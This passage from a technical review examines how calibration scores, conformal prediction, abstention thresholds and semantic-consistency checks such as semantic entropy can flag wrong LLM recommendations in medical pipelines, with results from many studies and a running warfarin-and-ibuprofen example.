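| 85% | 30 | 24 (80%) | 5 | 70% | 14.3% |
| 75% | 20 | 13 (65%) | 10 | 90% | 18.9% |
| 55% | 10 | 4 (40%) | 15 | 100% | 23.0% |

Weighting each gap by the share of answers in its row gives an ECE of 0.07, or 7 percentage points. Releasing every answer would release 23 wrong ones. With a threshold of 85 percent, the pipeline releases 70 answers, 10 of them wrong, and holds back 30, of which 17 were correct. This measure of risk gives every error the same weight, so a wrong dose counts the same as a wrong clinic address.

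If the developer replaced each confidence level with the accuracy observed in its row, the ECE would fall to 0, but the curve would stay the same because the answers would keep their order. Tagging all 100 answers 77 percent would also give an ECE of 0, but the tags would be useless for choosing which answers to release. A common measure of the ordering is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After Kumaran and colleagues adjusted the temperature, GPT-4o's token probabilities had an ECE of 0.046 and an AUROC of 0.90.

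### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past cases to attach a set of possible answers to each new case. These sets are guaranteed to contain the correct answer at least as often as the developer has specified.

Suppose a triage system assigns probabilities to four options: self-care, a routine appointment, same-day care and an ambulance. The developer takes 99 past cases with known correct options. Each case's score is 1 minus the probability the system gave the correct option, so a higher score means a worse prediction. For a 90 percent guarantee, the developer uses the 90th smallest score as the cutoff. In general, with n cases and a permitted error rate of α, the cutoff is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the scores are sorted from smallest to largest.

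If the cutoff is 0.8, the set for each new patient contains every option with a probability of at least 0.2. A set that contains only self-care gives a clear recommendation. One that contains both self-care and an ambulance is a good reason to escalate.

The guarantee follows from counting. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90:

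P(correct option is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds even if the system's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor system tends to produce large, unhelpful sets. It requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. This condition fails if the clinic starts seeing older patients, the vendor updates the generator, or records start arriving with missing entries. If 25 percent of the new patients have scores above 0.8, the sets will omit the correct option for 25 percent of them instead of 10 percent, with no warning in the output. To restore the guarantee, the developer needs recent cases with known correct answers.

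Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only on average across all patients. If 5 percent of patients take anticoagulants, the sets could omit the correct option for every one of them and still meet the 90 percent target, provided they omitted it for no more than about 5 percent of everyone else.

Some guarantees apply directly to the release decision. *I-CALM* (2026) turns a model's confidence into a rule for accepting answers, with a guaranteed limit on the share of accepted answers that are wrong. A rule like this also depends on new questions resembling the ones used to set it.

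### Measured calibration

Calibration figures for medical uses are scarce. The review *Large language models in healthcare* found that only a minority of studies reported calibration. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) reported it in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*. They gave 2,000 medical exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties, to six models released by the end of 2025. After each answer, they asked the model in a second prompt to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

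| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but only the fifth best calibrated, because it was overconfident. Specialty affected calibration more than the choice of model did. Average ECE ranged from 0.041 on skin conditions to 0.141 on social and preventive medicine, so a single figure for "medicine" could hide the areas where a tag is least reliable. Part of each figure is noise, since a perfectly calibrated model with 89 percent accuracy would still show an error of about 0.025 on 100 questions, even with all its answers in one bin. An ECE of 0.10 doesn't mean that at least one recommendation in ten is confidently wrong, although Boie and colleagues suggest it does.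 A model that stated 80 percent confidence and was right 90 percent of the time would have the same ECE.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested more recent models in finance, another field where a wrong answer can be expensive. Each model received a folder of invented financial documents and answered 41 questions, three times each. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of 90 or above for all 123 answers, with an average of 98.5, but only 82.9 percent were correct. Claude Fable 5 was much better calibrated. Its answers in that confidence range had an average confidence of 94.5, and 94.8 percent were correct. When the folder also contained irrelevant documents, Fable 5's answers in that range had an average confidence of 93.5, and 88.9 percent were correct.

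The automatic grader in this test marked some correct answers wrong because of how the models wrote them, so the true overconfidence is probably smaller than measured. In the harder condition, 72 percent of all wrong answers from six models had a stated confidence of 80 or more. That share fell to about 50 percent when Sánchez applied a provisional correction to the grading.

Some models have matched a person on trick questions and questions nobody could be expected to answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some about obscure facts such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. It used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25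 percent would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access. Five models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last at 0.367.

### Whether confidence changes the decision

A model can state its confidence accurately and still answer when it should decline. In January 2026, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this with a method they call RiskEval. The prompt offers 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining, and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence c can expect c − (1 − c)λ points from answering, so it should answer only if

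c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

The confidence required to answer is 50 percent when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, 91 percent when it is 10 and 99 percent when it is 100. Wang and colleagues tested ten models with penalties of up to 100 points on school mathematics, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The models hardly abstained more as the penalty rose, and their stated confidence and accuracy changed little. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

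The table shows scores for four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Dividing each score by 1 + λ keeps large penalties from dominating the average.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions consistent with it | Score from own decisions | Score with the rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
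| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |

For the last column, the researchers applied the formula themselves, using each model's stated confidence. This helped all ten models, but their scores stayed below 0, the score for refusing every question. Much of the gain came from answering fewer questions. On the science questions, enforcing the formula did slightly better than refusing every question for a few models. On the easy mathematics questions, it slightly lowered GPT-5 nano's score, because the model understated its confidence and the formula discarded correct answers.

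Other experiments show that confidence influences whether a model answers. Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o four-option questions with a fifth option to abstain, and it abstained less often when its token probabilities were high. They also altered the internal states associated with confidence in the open model Gemma 3. The model abstained 66.5 percent of the time when they lowered its confidence and 7.0 percent when they raised it.

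But this influence doesn't make the decisions good. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 percent of questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1 percent, only modestly above its 63.7 percent when it had to answer every question. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with GPT-4o abstaining on 84.6 percent of the factual questions it had previously got wrong but also on 65.1 percent of those it had got right.

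The wording of a prompt can affect how often a model abstains more than the stated stakes do. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told small open models to answer only if their chance of being correct exceeded a stated threshold. With the threshold at 75 percent, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. In *I-CALM*, multiplying the penalty for a wrong answer by 100 left GPT-5 mini's error rate on answered questions at about 42 percent, while multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 lowered it to 28.5 percent.

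These results favour applying the threshold in the pipeline's own code instead of asking the generator to do it. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) tested this approach against three ways of training a model to abstain. The external threshold gave an error rate 1.5 to 9.4 points lower at the same coverage when confidence was estimated from internal states. The developer can also adjust an external threshold without retraining the model.

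### Flags on drug-safety reports

In *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024) combined two uncertainty flags with a fixed check in pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for side effects. Their model translated Japanese reports of suspected side effects into English for safety staff. A wrong drug name could cause a false alarm about one medicine or hide a problem with another, even though the output was a translation rather than a recommendation.

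The document-level flag is meant to detect inputs that don't belong. It converts each document into a list of numbers and measures the distance to the most similar reports in the training data. To test it, the researchers mixed genuine reports with 25 other documents, including Wikipedia articles and fake case reports. The AUROC was 0.80, which means that if one genuine report and one of the other documents were picked at random, the genuine report would be rated less familiar about one time in five. Because the flag measures how unfamiliar the input is, it would not detect a bad translation of an ordinary report.

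The token-level flag highlights the words about which the model was least certain. For each token, it computes the entropy of the probabilities:

H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many are plausible. Experts reviewed 210 translations, and those they judged clinically accurate had higher average entropy than those they judged inaccurate. A reviewer who started with the most uncertain cases would therefore have seen the better translations first. Hakim and colleagues suggest that the model may have been most confident where it was most likely to be wrong. Averaging over a whole report could also hide one uncertain drug name among hundreds of easy words. The researchers showed the highlighting on an example but did not measure how often the highlighted words were wrong.

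The fixed check searches the Japanese source and the English translation for names in a drug dictionary, without using probabilities. It flags any drug that appears in only one of them, treating brand and generic names as equivalent. In 20 randomly chosen cases, it caught every invented drug name. Even if all 20 cases contained one, that result would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14 percent. The check could also miss a misspelled name when the correct spelling appeared elsewhere in the text. Reviewers found drug-name errors, including but not limited to invented names, in 59 percent of the translations.

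This early system used a small model, and later work has not moved far beyond such trials. Kim, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, reviewed 83 studies and found that most were retrospective, benchmark-based or proofs of concept. They conclude that the evidence supports supervised use for specific tasks, but not autonomous decisions about drug safety.

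### Thresholds that flag too little or too much

Confident errors are the most dangerous failure because no reasonable threshold catches them. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* found that models explaining scan results presented 88.4 percent of the worst errors with high confidence. Those models are now old, but GPT-5.6 Sol had the same problem in the finance test. All 21 answers marked wrong in the easier condition had a stated confidence of at least 90, so a pipeline that escalated everything below 90 would have escalated none of them.

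In that example, the tag would not have changed any decisions, even though the pipeline computed it every time. A displayed percentage also has no effect if neither the release rule nor the reader uses it. Developers can detect this by replaying past cases without the tag and counting how many outcomes change.

A strict threshold can flag almost every answer. If a hospital considers a wrong answer 100 times as bad as a correct one is good, the RiskEval formula requires 99 percent confidence, which few answers to hard questions will reach. Models can also decline too often under a lenient rule. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47 percent of questions in Kumaran and colleagues' study when told to do so only below 10 percent confidence. If nearly every recommendation carries a warning, the warnings don't help a reviewer decide which to read first.

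A threshold that once worked can also stop working, because the scale of the scores depends on the model, the prompt and the questions. On a benchmark of traditional Chinese medicine, *TCMQA* (2026) measured confidence as a margin computed from token probabilities and found that a margin of 3 meant different things for different models. Changing only the prompt can also shift the scores. In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, which covered epilepsy, different prompting methods raised average confidence by 14 to 35 percent. If accuracy doesn't rise to match, a fixed threshold will let through answers it used to block.

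A threshold's performance also depends on the questions used to calibrate it. Moon calibrated an external threshold on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another. With a required confidence of 75 percent, the threshold scored worse than just adding the line that offered "I abstain" as a reply. A change of model, prompt or patient group is therefore a reason to refit the threshold. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* found that further training for accuracy often weakened a model's own confidence signals, but a refitted estimator still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before.

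### Ranking cases with a badly calibrated score

A badly calibrated confidence score can still be useful if it tends to be lower for wrong answers. A clinic whose pharmacist can check 30 of every 100 recommendations needs only the ranking to choose which 30 to check. In the invented table, the 30 answers with the lowest confidence include 13 of the 23 errors, while 30 chosen at random would include about 7. These counts would be the same if every percentage in the table were 20 points too high.

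Real scores often rank answers in this way. In *TCMQA*, accuracy rose with the confidence margin in every model family. Gemini 3 Flash was badly overconfident in the RiskEval test on Humanity's Last Exam, where its calibration figures imply an accuracy of only about 39 percent. But when Wang and colleagues discarded its least confident answers in steps, accuracy averaged 53 percent across the steps, compared with about 39 percent if they had discarded answers at random.

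If a patient takes "94 percent" literally, or a rule releases anything above 95 percent, the score must match how often answers are right as well as rank them correctly. Some scores barely separate right answers from wrong ones, so no threshold would make them useful. In one condition of a breast-tissue study, *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research*, models had an average confidence of 67.6 and an accuracy of about 50 percent, and their confidence differed by less than one point between right and wrong answers. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) found that the stated confidence of two small models could not separate right from wrong answers on medical image questions that needed several steps of reasoning.

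A score that ranks recommendations well overall can still misplace a particular one. At 94 percent, the ibuprofen recommendation would be near the top of the list, and a pharmacist who checked the bottom 30 would not see it.

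## Semantic consistency checks

A semantic consistency check compares a recommendation with other text that should agree with it, which a confidence score does not do. The term covers four such comparisons, each suited to detecting different errors.

| What the check compares | An error it can detect | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers to the same question | The dose changes from one answer to the next | The same wrong dose every time |
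| Answers to rewordings that should not matter | The advice changes when "60% succeed" becomes "40% fail" | Advice that is wrong under every wording |
| An answer's reasoning and its conclusion | The reasoning rules out a drug that the conclusion recommends | Sound reasoning from a false starting point |
| The answer and its source text | The answer names a drug that the source does not mention | An accurate summary of an outdated guideline |

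The ibuprofen recommendation for the woman on warfarin could pass all four, because none of them tests the advice against her medication list.

### How semantic entropy is computed

Repeated answers are hard to compare because a model can word the same advice in many ways. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore grouped answers by meaning before measuring how much they varied. They aimed to detect confabulations, which are wrong claims that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked which mutation the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly answered KRAS G12D.

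The method has three steps. First, the developer samples several answers to the same question, with enough randomness to let them differ. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.

Next, a language model sorts the answers into groups by testing for entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers belong in the same group only if each entails the other in the context of the question. An answer that matches no existing group starts a new one.

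Finally, the developer estimates the probability p_c of each group c and computes the entropy:

SE = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

The group probabilities can come from the model's token probabilities. If the vendor does not expose those, the share of answers in each group works about as well.

Suppose a healthy 30-year-old asks what to do about a sore knee. Six of the ten answers recommend ibuprofen, three recommend paracetamol and one recommends rest and ice:

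SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If all ten answers to the woman on warfarin recommend ibuprofen, they form one group with a probability of 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. These values are not probabilities of error, so the developer has to choose a threshold using questions with known answers.

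The result also depends on what counts as the same meaning. If some of the ten answers recommended naproxen, a related painkiller, strict mutual entailment would put them in a separate group and the entropy would rise above 0. A rule that grouped drugs by class would keep the entropy at 0. Both drugs endanger this patient in much the same way, so the stricter rule might flag the recommendation, but only because the answers differ, not because it detected the danger.

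Long answers need an extra step because two samples may cover different points without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues split a long answer into factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and computed the entropy of new answers to those questions. For a recommendation, this could show whether the samples disagree about the drug, the dose or the duration.

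SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method published by Manakul and colleagues in 2023, compares an answer with other samples from the same model without grouping them. Its versions look for differences in content, contradictions, or words that rarely occur in the other samples. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later framework, includes a version of the word-frequency test, which raises the suspicion score when a drug name in the answer appears in few of the samples.

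### Detection results and their test sets

Most studies report AUROC, which here measures how well entropy separates wrong answers from correct ones. The results range from good to barely better than chance. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models. In *BEACON*, Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026) pooled 7,617 questions from seven test sets and used one older model, Mistral 7B. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used questions that invite common misconceptions.

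| Study | Test questions | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | Five sets on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences and arithmetic | 0.790 on average |
| Phillips and colleagues | TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions | 0.752 to 0.884, depending on the model |
| Bera and colleagues | Seven pooled sets, including unanswerable and yes/no questions | 0.595 |
| *The Confidence Manifold* | TruthfulQA, a set of questions about misconceptions | 0.58 |

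These figures cannot be ranked because the studies differ in much more than how they compute entropy. For example, their test sets provoke different kinds of error. Trivia questions about obscure facts often produce varying guesses, while questions about popular myths produce the same wrong answer repeatedly.

The two studies also labelled answers differently. Bera and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if its numerical similarity to every reference answer was below 0.85, so a correct answer with unusual wording could be marked wrong. Farquhar and colleagues checked their automatic labels against human judgements.

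A detection method can score very differently once the model has a source passage to read. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025) computes entropy over answers to reworded questions. The method reached an AUROC of 0.887 without passages but did poorly with them, which the study attributes to the rarity of errors. Rarity alone does not lower AUROC, although it makes the estimate less certain. The few errors that remain with a passage may also be harder to detect.

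Bera and colleagues combined semantic entropy with 30 other measures and raised the AUROC from 0.595 to 0.812. A SelfCheckGPT-style check scored 0.579. But when they trained and tested the combined method on each question set separately, it scored 0.54 to 0.75. The smaller training sets may explain part of the drop. The classifier trained on all the sets together may also have learned to recognise which set a question came from, which would help it predict errors because the share of wrong answers ranged from 27 to 85 percent across sets. A clinic whose questions are all of one kind may therefore get a lower AUROC than 0.812.

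### Errors that a model repeats every time

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied self-consistent errors, in which the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning as that answer. Drawing more samples only repeats the error, and because its entropy is 0, the lowest possible value, no entropy threshold can separate it from a correct answer that the model also repeats every time.

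In tests of four open models on trivia and school science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples. For self-consistent errors, it was 0.36 to 0.54, about as good as guessing or worse. As models grew larger, the varying errors became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so sampling detects a smaller share of a larger model's errors.

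A second model helped considerably. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer every time, only 9.6 percent led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues fed the first model's answer to a second model, recorded the second model's internal states, and trained a classifier on them to recognise errors. They then combined its score with that of a similar classifier trained on the first model's states:

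score = (1 − λ) × score from first model + λ × score from second model

The weight λ was the value that worked best on a separate set of questions. On self-consistent errors, the first model's classifier alone had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86, and the combination reached 0.81 to 0.93. In one test with a much larger second model, that model's score alone did almost as well as the combination (0.874 against 0.879). A hospital could therefore try using only the second model's score to check a commercial generator whose internal states it cannot read, as long as it runs an open model as the second model and has labelled answers for training.

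*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) comes closest to a replication on newer models. Participants in a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, 265,000 in all. Ding then ran a smaller test on Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 questions. The table covers GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. High agreement means at least 80 percent of the samples gave the same answer, a looser standard than Tan and colleagues used.

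| Model | Majority answer correct, all questions | Majority answer correct, high agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 64% |

Answers with high agreement were more likely to be correct for every model in the table, but only slightly for GPT-4.1. That model reached high agreement on 77 percent of the questions, and a pipeline that released all of those answers would have been wrong 48 percent of the time. Some of the questions may have faulty answer keys, so the true error rate could be lower. Ding also found that models from different vendors made some of the same confident errors, which limits how much a second model can help.

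Models that reason at length before answering make fewer errors, but those errors are more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this by switching the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off, which leaves everything else about the model unchanged. For each question, he computed the chance that two wrong answers are the same:

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

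Here n is the number of wrong answers and n_a is the number that give wrong answer a. If exactly four of five wrong answers are identical, C is (4 × 3) / (5 × 4), or 0.6. Reasoning raised the average C in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.61 to 0.74 for the larger model on GPQA Diamond. It also cut the share of questions that the models usually got wrong from 36.9 to 13.6 percent. A clinic that switched reasoning on would probably see fewer wrong recommendations but catch a smaller share of them by sampling.

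Repeated errors also limit what a strict threshold can achieve. Phillips and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model on biomedical questions and tried to use entropy to keep the error rate among released answers to 15 percent or less. They could not do so without withholding nearly all the answers, because so many errors had very low entropy. Adding a classifier trained on the model's internal states lowered the error rate.

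### Rewording the question

Advice can be the same in every sample and still depend on how the user phrased the question. To test for this, a developer rewrites the question without changing its meaning and compares the recommendations.

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether models give the same advice on high-stakes decisions when the same probability is worded differently. The researchers wrote 240 scenarios about healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights, in which someone considers an action such as starting a treatment or making an investment. They gave each scenario a 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent chance of success and worded each chance in three ways, which produced 2,880 prompts. The gain version might give a 60 percent chance of success, the loss version a 40 percent chance of not succeeding, and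 the neutral version the same probability in plainer words. Two annotators checked that the gain and loss versions described the same decision. Seven models answered each prompt with "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4 percent of cases. The rate ranged from 21.6 percent for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3 percent for GPT-4o mini, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 22.8 percent and GPT-5 at 33.4 percent. Reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.63 percent. The loss version usually made the advice more cautious, with 92 percent of the changes going from "uncertain" to "no" or from "yes" to "uncertain". A patient could be advised against a treatment or told that the choice was unclear, depending only on whether they described the same odds as a gain or a loss.

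Random variation explains little of this. In a follow-up with three models and more conversational prompts, answers to an identical prompt disagreed 7.1 percent of the time, while answers to the gain and loss versions disagreed 34.3 percent. Framing accounts for about 27 percentage points by the excess-change measure that Weng and colleagues used for safety judges, so resampling one version of the question would have missed most of the disagreement.

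Rewriting the prompt to state both probabilities, such as a 60 percent chance of success and a 40 percent chance of failure, worked best. It reduced the rate of changed advice from 34.2 to 6.7 percent, about the level of random variation. Telling the model to base its advice on the underlying probabilities reduced the rate only to 22.8 percent. Neither test shows that the advice improved, because most of the scenarios have no single correct answer.

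In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured whether models' answers were correct by comparing them with physicians' answers. They edited patient descriptions by swapping or removing the patient's gender, or making the tone more colourful or anxious. The models decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. On the original descriptions, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of physicians 91.7 percent of the time, slightly more than individual physicians did. A colourful tone lowered its accuracy by 10.1 points.

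An edit can accidentally change the medical facts, and anxiety may be relevant to a diagnosis. A repeat analysis therefore used only cases in which most physicians gave the same recommendation before and after the edit. Accuracy still fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B and 1.3 for MedGemma. Physicians' accuracy hardly changed, but selecting the cases this way makes that result almost inevitable. Matching recommendations also don't prove that the two versions were equivalent, because two patients can both need a clinic visit, one more urgently than the other. MedGemma was the steadiest of the five models and the least accurate on the original descriptions.

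### Reasoning that does not match the conclusion

The simplest semantic consistency check tests whether an answer's conclusion follows from its written reasoning. It would flag an answer that warns against anti-inflammatory painkillers and then recommends ibuprofen. It is harder to tell whether the stated reasons affected the conclusion, since a model can produce a plausible explanation for an answer it would have given anyway.

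*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested whether six models used the clinical concepts they cited when answering 150 medical exam questions. Each model gave an answer and listed the concepts behind it. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Only 23.3 percent of the removals changed the answer, and the paper treats the other concepts as cited but unused. That conclusion is too strong, because a case may contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a well-founded answer should stay the same when one is removed.

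They also found that concepts mattered less when a model's answers were more consistent (correlation −0.47). Part of this correlation probably comes from how they counted changes, because an answer that varies between identical runs will sometimes change after a concept is removed even if the removal had no effect. OpenBioLLM gave its usual answer in only 73 percent of identical runs. The study still shows that models can give the same answer for different reasons. MiniMax and MedGemma chose the same answer 94 percent of the time, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 9.3 percent.

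By contrast, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) concludes that the models it tested were not just matching superficial patterns. Across 3,033 combinations of hospital case and model, scores for diagnosis and for reasoning always differed by less than three points. But a high reasoning score only shows that an explanation resembled one from an expert panel, and a model could write such an explanation after producing the diagnosis.

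Some pipelines have the generator review its own answer. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to write something with a given property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then to judge whether it had that property. Models that were more consistent across the two tasks also reproduced more clinical mistakes from a collection confirmed by physicians, even after adjusting for medical exam accuracy. One possible reason is that a model inclined to approve everything will appear consistent while approving its own errors. Within a single model, however, consistency did not predict which concepts caused mistakes. The finding is a reason not to choose a generator for its consistency, but it doesn't help identify a particular bad recommendation.

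### Agreement with the source

An answer is faithful to its source if the source supports every claim the answer makes. A checker can split the answer into claims and test whether the source entails each one. This test runs only from source to answer, unlike the two-way test that semantic entropy uses to group answers, because a short answer need not repeat everything in a long guideline. It can detect invented drugs, altered doses and misquoted limits if the checker has the passages that the generator used.

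An answer can be faithful to its source and still leave out the most important sentence. If the source is the ibuprofen label, "take it with food if it upsets your stomach" could pass a consistency check while omitting the warning about anticoagulants. Detecting this requires checking whether the warnings in the source appear in the answer. The drug-dictionary check that Hakim and colleagues used on translated safety reports compares the source and the output in both directions, but only for drug names.

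The comparison can also be wrong. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* used six models to look for unsupported claims in summaries written for radiologists. The models' consistency with expert ratings was only 0.37 to 0.55, and they missed some invented claims and reported others that did not exist.

Faithfulness is also different from truth. An answer can be faithful but wrong if it accurately repeats an outdated guideline, and a correct warning is unfaithful if the source omits it.

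### From stable to correct

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of clinical uses of language models, says an answer is more trustworthy when repeated samples agree and recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate. The claim about trust is true on average. In Ding's data, agreement and correctness were positively correlated in all twelve comparisons, with coefficients from 0.20 to 0.59. But justifying a gate that releases every stable answer requires a stronger argument, which rests on four assumptions.

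One assumption behind semantic consistency checks is that a model without the right answer will give varying answers. This assumption often fails for misconceptions, which a model can learn from its training text as firmly as facts. *The Confidence Manifold* reports an average entropy on TruthfulQA of 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, too small a gap for reliable detection. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

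The argument also treats each sample as separate evidence. Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time. If its errors were independent across samples, it would give ten wrong answers in a row on about one question in 10 million (0.2 to the power of 10). If it instead always failed on the same fifth of the questions, it would do so on one question in five, with the same overall accuracy. Real models fall somewhere in between, since all the samples come from the same model and prompt.

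Chatbots can give consistent answers that are often wrong. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) repeated its tests three times and measured a repeatability of 0.971, where 1 is perfect. Average accuracy was 53.2 percent. When the chatbots gave free-text advice instead of choosing a triage level, accuracy was 58.9 percent, and in nearly all the errors they recommended care that was too urgent.

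A third assumption is that if an answer stays the same under resampling, it will also stay the same under other irrelevant changes. The framing results contradict this, as does the effect of option order. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 science questions, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer, judged by content rather than letter, on only 35 percent of them.

Finally, the argument assumes that a correct answer to the question is safe for the person asking. Ibuprofen is a reasonable answer to a general question about a sore knee, but it is dangerous for the woman on warfarin, even if every sample agrees on it.

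Disagreement can therefore justify holding back a recommendation, but agreement should not cancel a warning from another layer.

### When two different answers are both acceptable

Disagreement can also be a false alarm. The ten answers in the worked example have an entropy of 0.90 nats, even though ibuprofen, paracetamol and rest may all be reasonable for a healthy 30-year-old with a sore knee. The ten identical answers to the woman on warfarin have an entropy of 0. A pipeline that ranked the two cases by entropy would send the harmless one to a pharmacist first.

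Sometimes the grouping step creates the disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when a television service launched, to which some samples answered "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method counted them as different answers and wrongly predicted a confabulation. In a recommendation, it would likewise separate "take ibuprofen" from "take 400 mg of ibuprofen", which is useful if the dose matters but unhelpful if both answers are safe.

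Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, measured the effect of having a model decline to answer whenever its samples disagree. On trivia questions, this rule cut Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers from 14.8 to 2.1 percent of all questions, but also cut its correct answers from 79.9 to 58.4 percent. For Gemma 2 9B, it cut wrong answers from 22.0 to 11.3 percent and correct ones only from 77.0 to 74.0 percent. For Qwen2.5 3B, correct answers fell from 55.5 to 14.8 percent. Trivia questions usually have one right answer, so the rule could withhold more correct answers on medical questions with several acceptable treatments.

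Separating ambiguous questions from likely errors can reduce these false alarms. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses semantic entropy and other measures as inputs to a classifier for ambiguous questions and to models that predict errors. If a question is ambiguous, the system can ask for the missing detail instead of withholding the answer.

A developer can also group answers by their consequences. In triage, the check could treat two different home remedies as the same answer and flag a conflict only when some answers recommend self-care and others recommend an ambulance. For painkillers, the grouping might depend on whether each drug is safe for the patient, so the check would need the patient's record as well as the ten answers.

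## Cross-checks against an earlier risk estimate

The bleeding formula caught the ibuprofen recommendation because it used the woman's record, not the generator's answer. An upstream risk estimate like this lets the pipeline check whether a recommendation is cautious enough for the patient's level of risk.

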